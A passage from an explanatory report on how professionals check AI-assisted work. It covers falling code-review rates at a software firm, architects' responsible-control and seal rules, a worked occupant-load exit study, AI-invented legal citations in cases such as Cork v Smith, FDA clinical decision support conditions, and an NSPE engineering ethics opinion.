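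Plausibility is a poor guide to *p*, because language models write fluently whether or not they are right. One participant checked answers only if they "seem wrong or unclear to me". This approach would catch an absurd claim, but probably not a wrong date or an invented clause number in an otherwise sensible paragraph. People who know little about a subject most need to check, but they are also the least able to notice that something is wrong.

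People may also overstate how much they check. Ryser and colleagues found that some participants who said they verified everything accepted AI summaries without question. These participants may have thought of verification as looking up facts, and may not have expected any new facts in a summary of a document they had supplied. Yet summaries are among the outputs that take the most effort to check.

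### When output outpaces review

An organisation can run out of people to check AI output even if everyone works conscientiously. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed example, a study of 802 developers at a software company between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025, the company set a goal of doubling each engineer's completed pull requests, which are proposed code changes that colleagues can review before they take effect.

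The company reached its goal after ten months. Compared with early 2025, the number of pull requests had grown 3.1 times, but the number of reviewers only 1.5 times. The share of pull requests that a human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. The share that AI tools reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%.

The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but silently approved about twice as many as before. Because the total had grown so much, the percentages imply that the number of changes with a human comment rose by roughly two-thirds. The number that no human reviewed rose about ninefold.

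The loss of reviews had no obvious effect on quality. Developers did not reverse a larger share of changes, and they were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. Perhaps many of the lost reviews would have caught little. But these measures miss problems that develop slowly, such as code that nobody understands well enough to modify, and He and colleagues say they can't rule these out. They advise companies to plan review capacity as carefully as output, decide in advance which changes can go through without human review, and track the code that people no longer examine.

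Public code projects show a less consistent pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined projects from 224 organisations that develop AI. People reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no trace of AI, and the rate was typically about eight percentage points lower for those with traces of AI. The gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the results by contributor, so a few prolific contributors may account for much of it. The review rate for "fleet operators", apparently people who run many AI agents at once, fell from about 50% to below 30%.

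Reviewers seem to check AI-assisted code less closely when the contributor is less familiar with the project. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests written jointly by people and AI closed without an explicit review. Those from contributors with little ownership of the code went through faster, and with less scrutiny, than those from core members. A firm trying to save reviewers' time would presumably do the opposite and check newcomers' work most closely.

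### Sampling and its limits

A firm that can't check everything can check a random sample, which works well for finding common errors. If a tool is wrong one time in five, a sample of 20 outputs has a 99% chance of including at least one error. The firm can then investigate the tool or stop using it for that task. Sampling also gives an estimate of *p* for both rules, provided that the checks are thorough and the tool doesn't change in the meantime.

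Sampling is much worse at finding rare errors. Suppose two of the 1,000 outputs a firm produces in a year contain a dangerous mistake. If the firm checks 50 at random, it has about a 90% chance of missing both, even if its reviewers catch every error in the outputs they check. A clean result is also only modest reassurance. If a tool is wrong 3% of the time, a check of 100 random outputs would still find no errors about once in 20 attempts.

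Whether a firm can leave some AI outputs unchecked depends on the harm a mistake could do. If the worst outcome is an awkward sentence in a newsletter, the firm can accept a few. But if one output in 500 contains an error that would cost $5 million, the expected loss is $10,000 per output, and a check that finds only 60% of such errors is worth up to $6,000 each time. The average also understates the danger to a small practice, which may not survive a single $5 million claim. The firm should therefore check every output that could cause that kind of loss and check a sample of the rest.

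Sorting outputs this way requires someone to recognise the dangerous ones beforehand. A structural calculation is an obvious one. A summary of a site report looks safer, but it could leave out the one sentence about contaminated ground.

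## What must architects check before they seal AI-assisted work?

In the United States, the law attaches conditions to an architect's seal, so architects can't decide what to check on cost alone. The seal is a stamp that an architect signs and puts on drawings and specifications, usually before the client can get a building permit. Legal 500's *Reasonable Control* (2026), a paper on AI in architectural practice, describes the seal as a personal attestation of responsible control, given under a licence that the state can revoke. An architect who seals AI-assisted work therefore vouches for both its content and how it was produced.

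### What the seal attests

The National Council of Architectural Registration Boards (NCARB), whose members are the 55 US licensing boards, has a general definition of responsible control. NCARB's *AI & Architecture Survey* says the architect is responsible for exercising "the ultimate authority over" the design and technical decisions, and has the "knowledge and ability to oversee, delegate, and integrate" them. These decisions concern the project's instruments of service (drawings, specifications and similar documents) and how the project is carried out. All of this must conform to the standard of care.

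Whoever seals a drawing needs both the authority to change it and the knowledge to judge it. A firm's owner with no training in architecture may have only the authority, and an outside expert may have only the knowledge.

The standard of care, the usual measure of negligence, is the skill and diligence that a reasonably prudent architect would use in similar circumstances. It applies equally whether a person, a drafting program or a language model produced the drawing. NCARB's definition of responsible control refers to the standard of care, but the two cover different failings. An architect who directs a project closely but carelessly overlooks a missing exit has probably fallen below the standard of care. Sealing a stranger's drawings is a failure of responsible control, even if the drawings are flawless.

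The Mississippi State Board of Architecture's *Rules and Regulations* (2025) lists "plan stamping", or sealing work one didn't control, and negligence as separate offences. The minimum penalty for plan stamping is a suspension and a $2,500 fine, while for negligence it is a reprimand, a year's probation and the same fine. The board can depart from these guidelines, but it evidently regards plan stamping as serious in its own right.

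NCARB's definition lets architects delegate but doesn't say whether they can delegate to software. In its survey of people who had attended its webinar on AI, NCARB asked whether the definition "adequately allows practitioners to use artificial intelligence". NCARB seems to have regarded that as an open question.

### Why a final review may not be enough

Under Mississippi's rules, a document counts as prepared under an architect's responsible control only if the architect supervised its preparation, took part in it, and had "full knowledge" of it before the document was complete. The architect must also review the final version and make any necessary changes. Because this review can't replace the earlier involvement, it is risky for an architect to let an AI system produce a set of drawings, check them only at the end, and seal them, even if the check is thorough.

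Under the rules, architects do not exercise responsible control by reviewing, or even correcting, documents that people outside their supervision have already prepared. The stated reason is that these architects neither controlled the content nor knew it in detail while others were preparing it.

That provision refers to "individuals", so it may not apply to software. An architect could argue that an AI tool has no independence and works under their direction, as a drafting program does, although a language model, unlike a drafting program, may choose where a wall goes. Mississippi's rules on outside drafting services suggest how a strict board might respond. These services may not do any original design work, and the architect must keep evidence for at least five years that the design was their own. Mississippi's board has not said that it treats AI systems the same way. If it did, an AI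 system could draw up an architect's design but not propose one.

The Mississippi State Board of Architecture's *New Rules* (2026) states that, from 8 June 2026, architects may not delegate "critical decision-making responsibilities" to AI or other automated systems. The rule doesn't define "critical". The number of exits from a building is surely critical and the arrangement of notes on a sheet surely isn't, but many decisions fall in between, such as the choice of a waterproofing membrane.

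Other versions of the duty also cover the period before the documents are finished. NCARB's *Rules of Conduct*, as included in Wyoming's code, require control and detailed professional knowledge of the documents "during their preparation". Florida Administrative Code's *Responsible Supervising Control* lists records that can show an architect's control, including design sketches from various stages, notes of reviews and corrections, and project communications. The records must show control throughout the project. Another Florida rule says that an architect can't delegate the duty.

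Suppose one architect types "design a code-compliant office on this floor" and then reviews the 30 sheets that come back. A second architect first decides which code applies, how many people the office will hold and where the exits go, then has the AI draft the sheets a few at a time and changes them along the way. The final drawings could be identical, but only the second architect would have sketches, corrections and decisions to show a licensing board.

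A reasoning trace might show how the model arrived at the layout, but it would not help the first architect much, because the rules concern the architect's part in the work. A seal can therefore be improper even if the drawings are accurate.

The rules are looser for some material. Mississippi lets architects seal work that the law doesn't require an architect to prepare, if they review it, adopt it and integrate it into their own work. It also allows incidental contributions, such as a manufacturer's standard detail, if they come from "trusted sources" and the architect reviews and coordinates them. An architect might argue that an AI-drafted window schedule falls under one of these provisions, but it would be hard to argue that a language model is a trusted source in the same sense as the window's manufacturer.

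### Which texts bind architects?

Architects must follow state licensing laws and board rules. NCARB writes model laws and rules, but its *Model Rules of Conduct* says these rules are recommendations that boards have the authority to adopt. NCARB's *FY25 Annual Report* (2025) likewise says that new model wording on access to the licensing exam takes effect only where a state board adopts it. A writer for the Construction Specifications Institute knew of no state or territory that had adopted NCARB's model law in full (CSI, 2024). An architect licensed in three states may therefore have to follow three definitions of responsible control.

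NCARB's 2024 position on AI followed a workshop in which 150 board members disagreed about how regulators should approach the technology. Building Enclosure's *NCARB’s Issues Statement on the Use of AI in Architecture* reports that they nearly reached consensus on two points: regulators should not limit technology that helps architects protect the public, and any rule on AI must keep the licensed architect in responsible control. NCARB considers evaluating particular tools outside its expertise. It planned to reassess whether the existing idea of responsible control suits AI and to consider whether architects should declare their use of AI.

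Legal 500's paper also refers to NCARB model provisions, which would bind architects only where a state adopted them. The provisions did not come from the three draft resolutions that NCARB circulated to its members in January 2026. Those dealt with a British recognition agreement, tidying old policies, and certification for architects who had taken historic exams (California Architects Board, *Board Meeting*, 2026).

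Some regulators are still early in this process. In November 2025, the California Architects Board was considering the potential benefits and risks of AI, and invited a retired lawyer from the state's motor vehicle department to talk about regulating new technology. AI was on the agenda again in February 2026, but the draft minutes in the board's May papers record only a general update from NCARB under that item.

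The Interorganizational Council on Regulation (ICOR) has published principles for several professions. CLARB, the landscape architecture regulators' council and one of ICOR's four member organisations, describes ICOR as a body that supports licensing boards. ICOR doesn't license anyone, so its principles can influence boards but don't bind architects.

The American Institute of Architects (AIA), a membership body, publishes both binding and advisory texts. Under its *2026 Code of Ethics and Professional Conduct* (2026), the Rules of Conduct are mandatory for members, and breaking one is grounds for discipline. AIA's *Guidance for the Responsible Use of AI by Architecture and Design Firms* (2025) is advisory, although it often uses the word "must". It is dated 22 October 2025, but AIA published it in January 2026, according to a later AIA article. Besides covering checking, it tells firms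 to disclose AI use to clients, write internal policies and set expectations for subconsultants.

The Royal Architectural Institute of Canada (RAIC) issued a statement on 28 April 2026 that encourages architects to be transparent when AI contributes meaningfully to their work (RAIC, 2026). Provincial regulators, not RAIC, license Canadian architects.

The United Kingdom has a similar division. The Architects Registration Board (ARB) keeps the statutory register and can discipline registered architects, while the Royal Institute of British Architects (RIBA) is a membership body. RIBA has an expert advisory group on AI and has published a report on the subject (RIBA, 2025), but the report isn't binding. Architects' enforceable duties come from ARB's code of conduct and, for members, RIBA's own. British architects don't seal drawings as American architects do, so they have no direct equivalent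 of the rule against sealing work they didn't direct.

| Text | Whom it binds | What it requires for AI-assisted work |
|---|---|---|
| Mississippi State Board of Architecture rule 4.5.2 | Architects licensed in Mississippi | The architect directs the preparation, reviews the final documents and keeps critical decisions |
| NCARB position, 2024 | Nobody directly | The architect stays in responsible control and meets the standard of care |
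| ICOR principles | Nobody directly | Qualified human review that suits the work |
| AIA guidance, 2025 | Nobody directly | Qualified professionals review and validate all outputs |
| RAIC statement, 2026 | Nobody directly | Architects review and verify outputs before relying on them |

Legal 500's paper explains that a published method may become relevant in a dispute if a firm adopts it, a contract includes it, or a qualified witness recognises it. Publication alone doesn't make it the standard of care. An architect who writes AIA's advisory guidance into a contract may therefore become obliged to follow it.

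### Is "review all outputs" too vague?

As Legal 500 notes, none of the American publications establishes a single binding method of verification. Neither RAIC's statement nor Mississippi's rule prescribes one either. AIA wants outputs "reviewed and validated" and RAIC wants them "reviewed and verified", but neither defines the terms. If validation means judging whether something suits its purpose, AIA doesn't clearly tell architects to look up the facts first.

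Suppose three architects are each asked to review an AI summary of the fire-safety rules for a school. The first reads the summary and finds it sensible. The second looks up every clause it cites. The third also reads the surrounding sections of the code for exceptions the summary left out. All three could truthfully say they had reviewed it, but the first would miss a plausible but invented rule, and the first two would probably miss an omission.

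The word "all" is also a problem. An architect may generate 60 images in an afternoon to explore the mood of a lobby, and carefully validating each one would serve no purpose. People who can't follow an instruction literally have to decide for themselves when it applies, and a busy person may decide that it rarely does.

It is reasonable for AIA to keep its guidance general, because the document covers everything from marketing proposals to energy models, and no single procedure would suit them all. A detailed checklist could also go out of date quickly, or encourage architects to stop checking once they had ticked every box. AIA seems to expect firms to supply the detail. The self-assessment in its online toolkit includes a question about how a firm verifies AI-generated outputs before use.

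That is a fair division of work, provided firms do their part. A firm can turn "review the specification" into "check that every standard it cites is current, and that every product meets the performance we need". Staff can follow this, and a colleague can later tell whether they did. A national body could reasonably give a few examples at this level of detail without trying to cover every task.

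### The method proposed in *Reasonable Control*

Legal 500's paper proposes such a method, called Reasonable Control, which is easy to confuse with the legal duty of responsible control. The method is voluntary, and the paper states that adopting it neither proves compliance with licensing law nor protects a firm from liability.

In an imagined failure, a language model drafts a code study, the document that sets out which building-code requirements apply to a project. The study cites a provision for the fire-resistance rating of the structural frame, meaning how long the frame must withstand a fire. The provision isn't in the jurisdiction's adopted code, because the model has combined the base code with an amendment from somewhere else. The team accepts the study under deadline pressure. The architect sees the conclusion but never reads the provision, then seals the set, and the authorities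 issue the permit.

Months later, someone finds the error, perhaps an official reviewing a revision, a contractor pricing a correction or an expert working on a dispute. They will want to know how it got in and who checked it. Nobody traced the citation to the adopted code, because the firm had no procedure assigning anyone to do so.

Tracing it might have taken ten minutes, and the architect wouldn't have needed to know how the model works. According to the paper, architects don't need that knowledge, but they should be able to test the output, recognise its limits and withhold approval if confidence in it isn't justified. How much they should check depends on how hard the output is to verify and what could happen if it is wrong.

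Under the method, a suitably qualified professional checks each material AI contribution against an authoritative source before anyone relies on it. As the work proceeds, the firm records the contribution, the test, the source, the verifier and the result. Without that record, someone may still have checked, but the firm would have to rely on people's memories of a project they may have finished years ago to show it.

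The paper only proposes the method and doesn't present a trial showing that it catches more errors. Staff can fill in a form without looking carefully, just as software developers can approve an AI agent's requests without reading them. A record can also hurt the firm, because an opposing lawyer can use it to show which check the architect skipped. If each record takes three minutes, 40 of them add two hours to a project, which is easy to justify for fire ratings but not for lobby images.

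Still, the requirement to name a source addresses the weakness that caused the imagined failure. An architect can write "reviewed" after reading only the AI's text, but to cite a section of the adopted code, the architect has to open the code or knowingly record something false. Regulators are beginning to ask for similar records. In its 2025 *Guidelines on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying Services*, for example, the North Carolina Board of Examiners for Engineers and Surveyors asks engineers to keep detailed records that include data inputs and outputs.

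### An exit study for a small office

A second example shows how a correct calculation can still give the wrong answer. Suppose an architect asks a language model how many exits a 5,000-square-foot office needs. The answer depends partly on the occupant load, the number of people the exits must serve. Under the International Building Code, a model code that most US states and many cities adopt in some form, the architect divides the floor area by a set area per person to get this number.

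The 2015 edition of the code allowed 100 square feet per person in business areas, and the 2018 edition raised this to 150. Both figures use gross area, which includes corridors and closets. In both editions, an office space can have a single exit only if its occupant load is 49 or less.

| Adopted edition | Area per person | Occupant load | Is one exit possible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 100 sq ft | 5,000 ÷ 100 = 50 | No |
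| 2018 | 150 sq ft | 5,000 ÷ 150 = 33.3, rounded up to 34 | Yes, if the space meets the other conditions |

A language model was probably trained on documents that use each figure, so it could output either. An architect who only repeated the division would not catch a wrong figure. The architect has to find out which edition the jurisdiction has adopted (it may not be the newest), whether local amendments change the figure, and which edition governs this permit application.

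The same problem arises in any office between 4,900 and 7,350 square feet, the areas at which the calculated occupancy reaches 49 people under the older and newer editions. Using the older figure by mistake might make the client pay for an unnecessary exit, while using the newer one by mistake could leave 50 people with one exit where the adopted code requires two.

The architect must also confirm the area. Under the 2015 edition, a 5,000-square-foot office is only 100 square feet over the single-exit limit, so a small measuring error could change whether it needs a second exit. The model may have taken the area from an old plan, or from a lease that gives the usable area instead of the gross area.

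The architect must next confirm what people will do in each part of the space. A conference room with tables and chairs holds more people than the same area of desks, so the code counts one person for every 15 square feet of net area there. If 600 of the 5,000 square feet is a conference room, that room counts for 40 people. The other 4,400 square feet adds 30 under the 2018 edition, for a total of 70, so the office needs two exits even with that edition's more generous figure.

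The code also limits how far people can walk before they have a choice of two routes out. For an office with more than 30 people, the limit is 75 feet without sprinklers and 100 feet with them. Suppose the office is 100 feet long and 50 feet deep, its only door is in the middle of a long wall, and people have a choice of routes once they reach the door. The far corners are about 71 feet from the door in a straight line, but 100 feet for someone who has to walk down one aisle and then along another. Without sprinklers, whether one exit is legal could depend on how the desks are arranged.

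Finally, the architect must check where the office is. If it takes up the whole second floor of a building, a different table applies and the single-exit limit falls to 29 people, so an occupant load of 34 would be too high. If the building already exists, the jurisdiction may apply a separate code for existing buildings.

With the conference room included, the five-part record for this study might look like this.

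| Entry | What the architect might write |
|---|---|
| Contribution | A language model drafted the occupant load and exit count |
| Test | Looked up the area per person and single-exit limit, measured each room, recalculated the load |
| Source | 2018 code as adopted by the city, local amendments, current floor plan |
| Verifier | Name and role of the architect, and the date |
| Result | Draft gave 50 people; corrected to 70; two exits required |

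In this case the model correctly concluded that two exits were required, but its number was wrong. The number still needs correcting because the firm may use it again, for example to calculate the required exit width.

### What the architect can verify, and what takes judgement

Architects can check much of an AI-assisted drawing set against sources outside it. They can trace code citations to the adopted code, measure areas on the current plan, and confirm in the manufacturer's current information that the exact model of a product has the stated fire rating or strength. Legal 500's paper gives the example of a specification that cites a withdrawn standard, an error someone would notice only by checking the standard's status.

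Architects can also check that drawings agree with each other, though this is tedious. The change from 49 people to 50 affects the doors as well as the number of exits, because doors serving 50 or more people must generally open in the direction people leave. If an AI tool corrects the occupant load in the code study, somebody has to make sure that the floor plan, door schedule and hardware specification agree with it, since each document can look fine by itself. Automated code-checking software can help with rules of this kind.

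Validation depends on facts and priorities that may not be in any document available to the AI. Suppose the client with the 5,000-square-foot office mentions that 60 people will work there. The occupant load of 34 is then the wrong basis for the design, even with no conference room. An architect who knows that more people will be present can't rely on the code's calculation and must design the exits for the actual number. Checking only the AI's arithmetic against the code would not have revealed the problem.

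A paving material may meet every slip-resistance standard and still be a poor choice for a shaded entrance that stays icy until noon. Architects learn about such conditions from site visits and conversations with the client, so it makes sense to compare the AI's proposal with their notes from these as well as with the code.

It is usually better to verify first, since there is little point in debating whether a layout suits the client if its only exit is illegal. But a quick look at suitability can save an hour of checking citations for a scheme the client would never accept. Architects can't safely assume that work that passes one kind of check will pass the other. For example, the fire-resistance citation in the imagined code study could have belonged to an excellent design.

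### What insurers ask

Professional liability insurance covers claims that an architect was negligent. According to Legal 500's paper, insurers are examining how design firms use AI, and a firm may have to explain how it checks AI-assisted work and provide evidence. The paper suggests asking which parts of the last set of documents a firm sealed were AI-assisted, who verified them, and against which code edition, standard or product data. An official, an insurer or an opposing lawyer could ask the same questions.

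A firm should be careful how it describes its checks on an insurance application. If it writes "We review everything" but has no evidence of this, the statement could cause trouble after a claim, when the insurer compares it with what happened. The firm should make a narrower promise that it can keep, such as "We trace all code citations in sealed documents to the adopted code and record who did it."

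The paper also advises firms to review their cover with their brokers and look for exclusions that affect AI-assisted services. The wording of an exclusion could determine whether the insurer pays. If a policy excludes claims about AI software that the firm sells to others, an architect who sealed the faulty code study would probably still have cover. But if it excludes any claim connected with the use of AI, the insurer might refuse to pay because a language model wrote the first draft, even if a person had read and approved every page. Good checking records can help a firm negotiate better terms, but they can't override an exclusion already in the policy.

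Contracts with clients can also create a gap in insurance coverage. Professional liability policies commonly exclude obligations that exist only because the architect agreed to them. A client nervous about AI might ask the architect to guarantee that all AI-assisted documents are free of errors. The standard of care doesn't require perfection, so an architect who signs may have to pay for a breach without the insurer's help. A promise to use reasonable care in checking AI-assisted work is closer to what the policy covers.

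## What do law, medicine, engineering and auditing require of the person who checks?

Lawyers, doctors, engineers and auditors are also answerable for AI-assisted work, but they don't all have to check the same things or keep the same records. English judges have told lawyers which sources to check AI research against. Auditors have to keep records that someone who didn't work on the audit could follow. In US medicine, the most relevant rule concerns the software, and exempts some of it from regulation if doctors can review the basis for its recommendations.

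### Law: do the authorities exist?

The American Bar Association (ABA) published Formal Opinion 512, on lawyers' use of AI, in July 2024. The opinion is advisory and interprets the ABA's model rules, which states adopt in their own versions. Under the opinion, lawyers must review AI output, including its citations to statutes and earlier court decisions, and correct any errors before they submit it to a court. For other work, the amount of checking depends on the tool and the task. A lawyer who has checked a tool's summaries against a sample of contracts and found them accurate may not have to read every contract in the full set.

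A commentary in the National Law Review objects to this use of past experience, because developers keep changing their models and last week's results may not apply today. The ABA itself calls the tools "a rapidly moving target". The objection is sound if a firm tests a tool only once, but the firm could repeat the test whenever the model changes.

The English courts are stricter about legal research. The leading decision is the High Court's *Ayinde -v- London Borough of Haringey, and Al-Haroun -v- Qatar National Bank* (2025), which covers two cases. In one, a barrister cited five decisions that don't exist. In the other, a solicitor relied on his client's research, and 18 of the 45 citations were to cases that don't exist.

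The court held that anyone who uses AI for legal research has a professional duty to check the results against authoritative sources before using them to advise a client or address a court. The sources it listed were the government's legislation database, the National Archives' database of judgments, the official Law Reports and the databases of reputable publishers. Lawyers who rely on somebody else's AI research have the same duty, just as they are responsible for a trainee's work. The judges also wanted managing partners and heads of chambers to take practical measures, and said that courts would ask in future whether they had.

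A court can respond to a failure to check with a public reprimand, a costs order, referral to a regulator or, in the worst cases, contempt proceedings or referral to the police. In *Ayinde*, the court referred the lawyers to their regulators. The law firm Greenberg Traurig also lists a wasted costs order, which makes lawyers pay for costs their conduct caused. That order was made in an earlier judgment in the same dispute, according to ICLR's law reports entry, *R (Ayinde) v Haringey London Borough Council* (2025).

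### How three solicitors missed an invented rule

The High Court's *Anthony Malcolm Cork & Anor v Mark Smith* (2026), or *Cork v Smith*, describes in unusual detail a failure to check. An insolvency practitioner was moving to a new firm, and solicitors at Pinsent Masons applied for a routine order transferring his cases to someone else. The draft order would also release him from liability for his work on them. In March 2026, the judge asked what power he had to grant that release for liquidations.

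A junior solicitor ("Lawyer A" in the judgment) put the question to an AI program that the firm was piloting. The program made up a quotation from rule 12.37(5) of the insolvency rules that expressly gave courts the power. The real rule concerns who may apply for a transfer.

Before Lawyer A sent the first letter, at least five of the program's replies included advice to check the wording against an official or legal database. According to one reply, the check would take only a few minutes. Lawyer A sent the letter nine minutes after that reply, having removed the quotation marks but left the invented text in italics after the words "provides as follows".

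Two solicitors senior to Lawyer A had approved the letter. The senior associate had once looked for such a power herself and found none, so she assumed that Lawyer A had found something she had missed. The partner assumed the quotation was accurate and replied that the documents looked "good to go". The senior associate gave the letter only a cursory review because the partner had already checked it. Neither knew that AI was involved, and neither looked up the rule.

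The judge looked up the rule on the government's free legislation website. When he asked for an explanation, Lawyer A pasted the full rule into the AI program, which correctly replied that the quoted wording wasn't there. Yet the firm told the court in its second letter that the wording was a summary of several provisions. Lawyer A had prepared this explanation with the program, partly by pasting in the senior associate's messages about the need to explain the reasoning.

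The second letter was an after-the-fact explanation. The judge thought Lawyer A might have been trying to draw out the program's "reasoning" without realising that it had none.

The published judgment served as a public reprimand for the firm and the two supervisors. Pinsent Masons had already reported itself to the Solicitors Regulation Authority and agreed to pay its former clients' extra costs. The judge found Lawyer A's conduct "very troubling", but thought it suggested serious carelessness more than dishonesty, and left the matter to the regulator. He added that if the firm had admitted the real cause and apologised, paying the costs might have been enough.

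The firm's policy already required staff to check the facts in all AI output. Neither the policy extracts in the judgment nor *Ayinde* requires lawyers to log each check. The court could reconstruct events only because the AI program had stored 59 pages of chat. Without that record, the court would have had to rely on three solicitors' memories.

### How many court decisions involve invented material?

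Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, tracks legal filings that contain hallucinations, meaning false material that an AI system presents as fact. He had identified 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). He finds them through referrals, targeted searches and automated extraction.

Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* database covers decisions in which a court or tribunal found or implied that somebody had relied on hallucinated material, plus a few in which AI use was alleged but unconfirmed. Invented citations are the most typical problem, but some entries concern false quotations or other AI-generated arguments, so the figure of 2,334 is not strictly a count of invented citations.

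Most of the people in the database probably aren't lawyers. Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, analysed the 1,492 US entries available on 12 October. Of these, 885 involved people representing themselves and 587 involved lawyers. Only 116 of the lawyers' entries recorded a professional sanction. Among the lawyers' entries that gave a dollar amount, the median was $3,000, but some of these sums were the other side's legal fees, not fines.

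The database also misses cases. The Volokh Conspiracy's *In One Day (Mar. 31), 17 U.S. Court Decisions Noting Suspected AI* (2026) gives three reasons: courts don't spot every hallucination, they don't always mention the ones they spot, and most decisions come from state trial courts whose rulings are hard to search. A separate British list, Lee's *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026), had reached 100 suspected and confirmed cases by 28 October. Nobody knows how many AI-assisted filings were accurate, so neither list gives an error rate.

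The number of new cases appears to be falling. Charlotin logged 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second and 376 in the third, though the decline could shrink if he later finds more decisions from recent months. He attributes it mostly to better AI models and tools. He doesn't consider the total number of cases very large.

Some lawyers have used AI to check AI. The lawyers who filed the six invented citations mentioned earlier defended them, then gave the court copies of the supposed decisions, which ChatGPT had also generated. They and their firm had to pay $5,000. The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) describes a Louisiana lawyer whose clerk found invented quotations in a draft. The lawyer asked Claude to correct them and filed the result without reading it. The judge found seven quotations that were false or misrepresented,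 fined the lawyer $1,000 and ordered him to take a three-hour course.

Lawyers still need to check what specialist research tools produce. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article by Magesh and colleagues that found hallucination rates of 17% to 33% in legal tools that retrieve documents before answering. Newer versions may do better. The library also reports a new state court rule that requires filers to verify that their authorities "exist and are accurately cited". These are separate checks, because a real case may not support the point a lawyer cites it for.

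### Medicine: can the doctor review the basis?

US doctors who follow bad AI advice can face a malpractice claim or action against their licence, as they can for other poor decisions. They have to judge whether a recommendation suits the patient, using their own examination, the test results and medical guidelines. The usual record of that judgment is the patient's notes, which may not show how carefully the doctor considered the AI's advice.

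A separate federal law concerns the software. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including much of the software that doctors use. Congress excluded some decision-support software from the definition of a device in 2016. To qualify, software must meet four conditions, which the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains:

- It doesn't analyse medical images or signals from diagnostic equipment.
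- It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's records or a clinical guideline.
- It supports or gives recommendations to a health care professional.
- Its purpose includes enabling that professional to "independently review the basis" for the recommendations, so that they don't rely primarily on them when deciding about a patient.

Software that fails any of the four conditions is still legal. The FDA regulates it as "device" decision support, according to the law firm Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026). The image-reading tools in the trials described earlier would fail the first condition no matter how good their explanations were.

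The FDA's current guidance dates from 29 January 2026 and replaces a version published 23 days earlier. It is a nonbinding explanation for developers of how the FDA interprets the independent-review condition. According to the law firm Frier Levitt, the FDA recommends that the software or its labelling identify the intended use, the intended patients and the information the software needs. The FDA also recommends a plain-language account of how the developers built and validated the algorithm. Katten, another law firm, adds that doctors should see the relevant facts about their own patient, along with anything important that is known or unknown.

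Suppose a program recommends a lower dose of a drug because a patient's kidneys are working poorly. It could show the kidney test result, its date and the passage from the dosing guideline, and warn that the record contains no current weight. A doctor could check the recommendation in a minute or two and would know to weigh the patient.

The review also has to be feasible in the time available, since a long list of sources is of little use to a doctor who has 30 seconds to act. When the FDA applies this condition, it now considers how urgent the decision is and how much the software automates, according to an article in the National Law Review.

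The FDA's 2026 guidance is more lenient about software that gives a single recommendation instead of a list of options, according to Hardian Health's *The FDA’s 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update*. The way radiologists used a list in Spitzer and colleagues' study suggests that a list isn't necessarily safer.

### Could a language model pass the test?

Wireless Life Sciences' *FDA CDS Guidance* (2026) reports that the FDA holds generative AI to the same conditions as simpler software, including that a clinician can independently assess the basis for its output.

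Whether a language model can let doctors review the basis for its recommendation depends on what "basis" means. If it means the computation that produced the recommendation, no current language model clearly qualifies, even if it displays a reasoning trace. A fluent paragraph of reasons could make doctors feel that they had reviewed the basis when they hadn't.

If "basis" means the medical evidence for the recommendation, a narrow tool could plausibly qualify. The dosing program above could use a language model to find the guideline passage and summarise the patient's notes. The doctor would then check the recommendation against the passage and the notes, and it wouldn't matter much how the model found them. This reading fits what the FDA wants developers to show, which mostly concerns the patient and the evidence for the tool.

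A diagnosis that a general chatbot suggests from a typed description would be much harder for a doctor to check. The chatbot may accept almost any question, so its maker can't easily say which patients it is meant for or validate it for all of them. If the evidence is scattered across 20 articles of varying quality, the doctor might need an afternoon to review it. The maker may instead say that the chatbot isn't intended for medical decisions, which raises a different regulatory question from whether doctors can check it.

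The condition also concerns what the software is intended to enable, so meeting it doesn't prove that doctors review anything. A tool that cites its sources, like the one Chanda and colleagues tested, could satisfy a reasonable reading of the condition and still mislead careful users.

### Engineering: who is in responsible charge?

The Board of Ethical Review of the US National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) publishes opinions on anonymised cases. Its opinion on AI concerns "Engineer A", an environmental engineer whose client wanted a report on a groundwater contaminant and design documents for changes to the groundwater infrastructure at the site. Engineer A was confident about the science but less confident about writing, and the mentor who used to review the engineer's work had retired.

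Engineer A used a language model to draft the report, checked its key facts against journal articles and edited the text. An AI drafting tool produced the plans, which received only a high-level review. The client found misaligned dimensions and missing safety features, including some that local regulations required, and told Engineer A to correct these errors.

The board had no objection in principle to either use of AI. It accepted Engineer A's check of the report because the engineer knew the subject and had been thorough, but it criticised the engineer for entering the client's private information into a public tool without permission and for leaving out citations. The more serious failure was with the drawings, which Engineer A had given so little attention that the engineer failed to maintain responsible charge.

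Responsible charge is the engineering counterpart of the responsible control that architects must have before they seal a drawing. The National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) defines it as active engagement in the engineering process from conception to completion. The engineer must make the engineering decisions personally, or direct and control the people who make them. Reviewing finished documents without having taken part in the design isn't enough.

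The opinion doesn't fully settle how this definition applies to AI. AI also drafted Engineer A's report, which a person then checked, and the board accepted that part. So it is unclear whether a meticulous check of the finished drawings would have been enough. As with architects, the safer approach is to direct the drawings as they develop.

The board also found that Engineer A had no duty to tell the client about the AI unless their contract required it, which treats AI like any other design software. The Texas Board of Professional Engineers and Land Surveyors similarly describes AI as a tool that its laws and rules don't directly ban. Engineers must still check the AI's work under both approaches, but neither provides a way to do so. If a drafting tool can't show which regulation it used for a guardrail, the engineer has to find out.

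NSPE's opinions are guidance for the profession. State boards decide whether to discipline a licensed engineer, and a client who loses money can also sue for negligence. Some boards, including North Carolina's, expect records of AI use.

### Auditing: could a stranger follow the work?

An auditor gives an opinion on whether a company's accounts are fair. The engagement partner, the senior auditor in charge of the audit, shares responsibility for that opinion with the firm. Most of the work is testing the company's figures against evidence such as contracts, invoices and bank confirmations.

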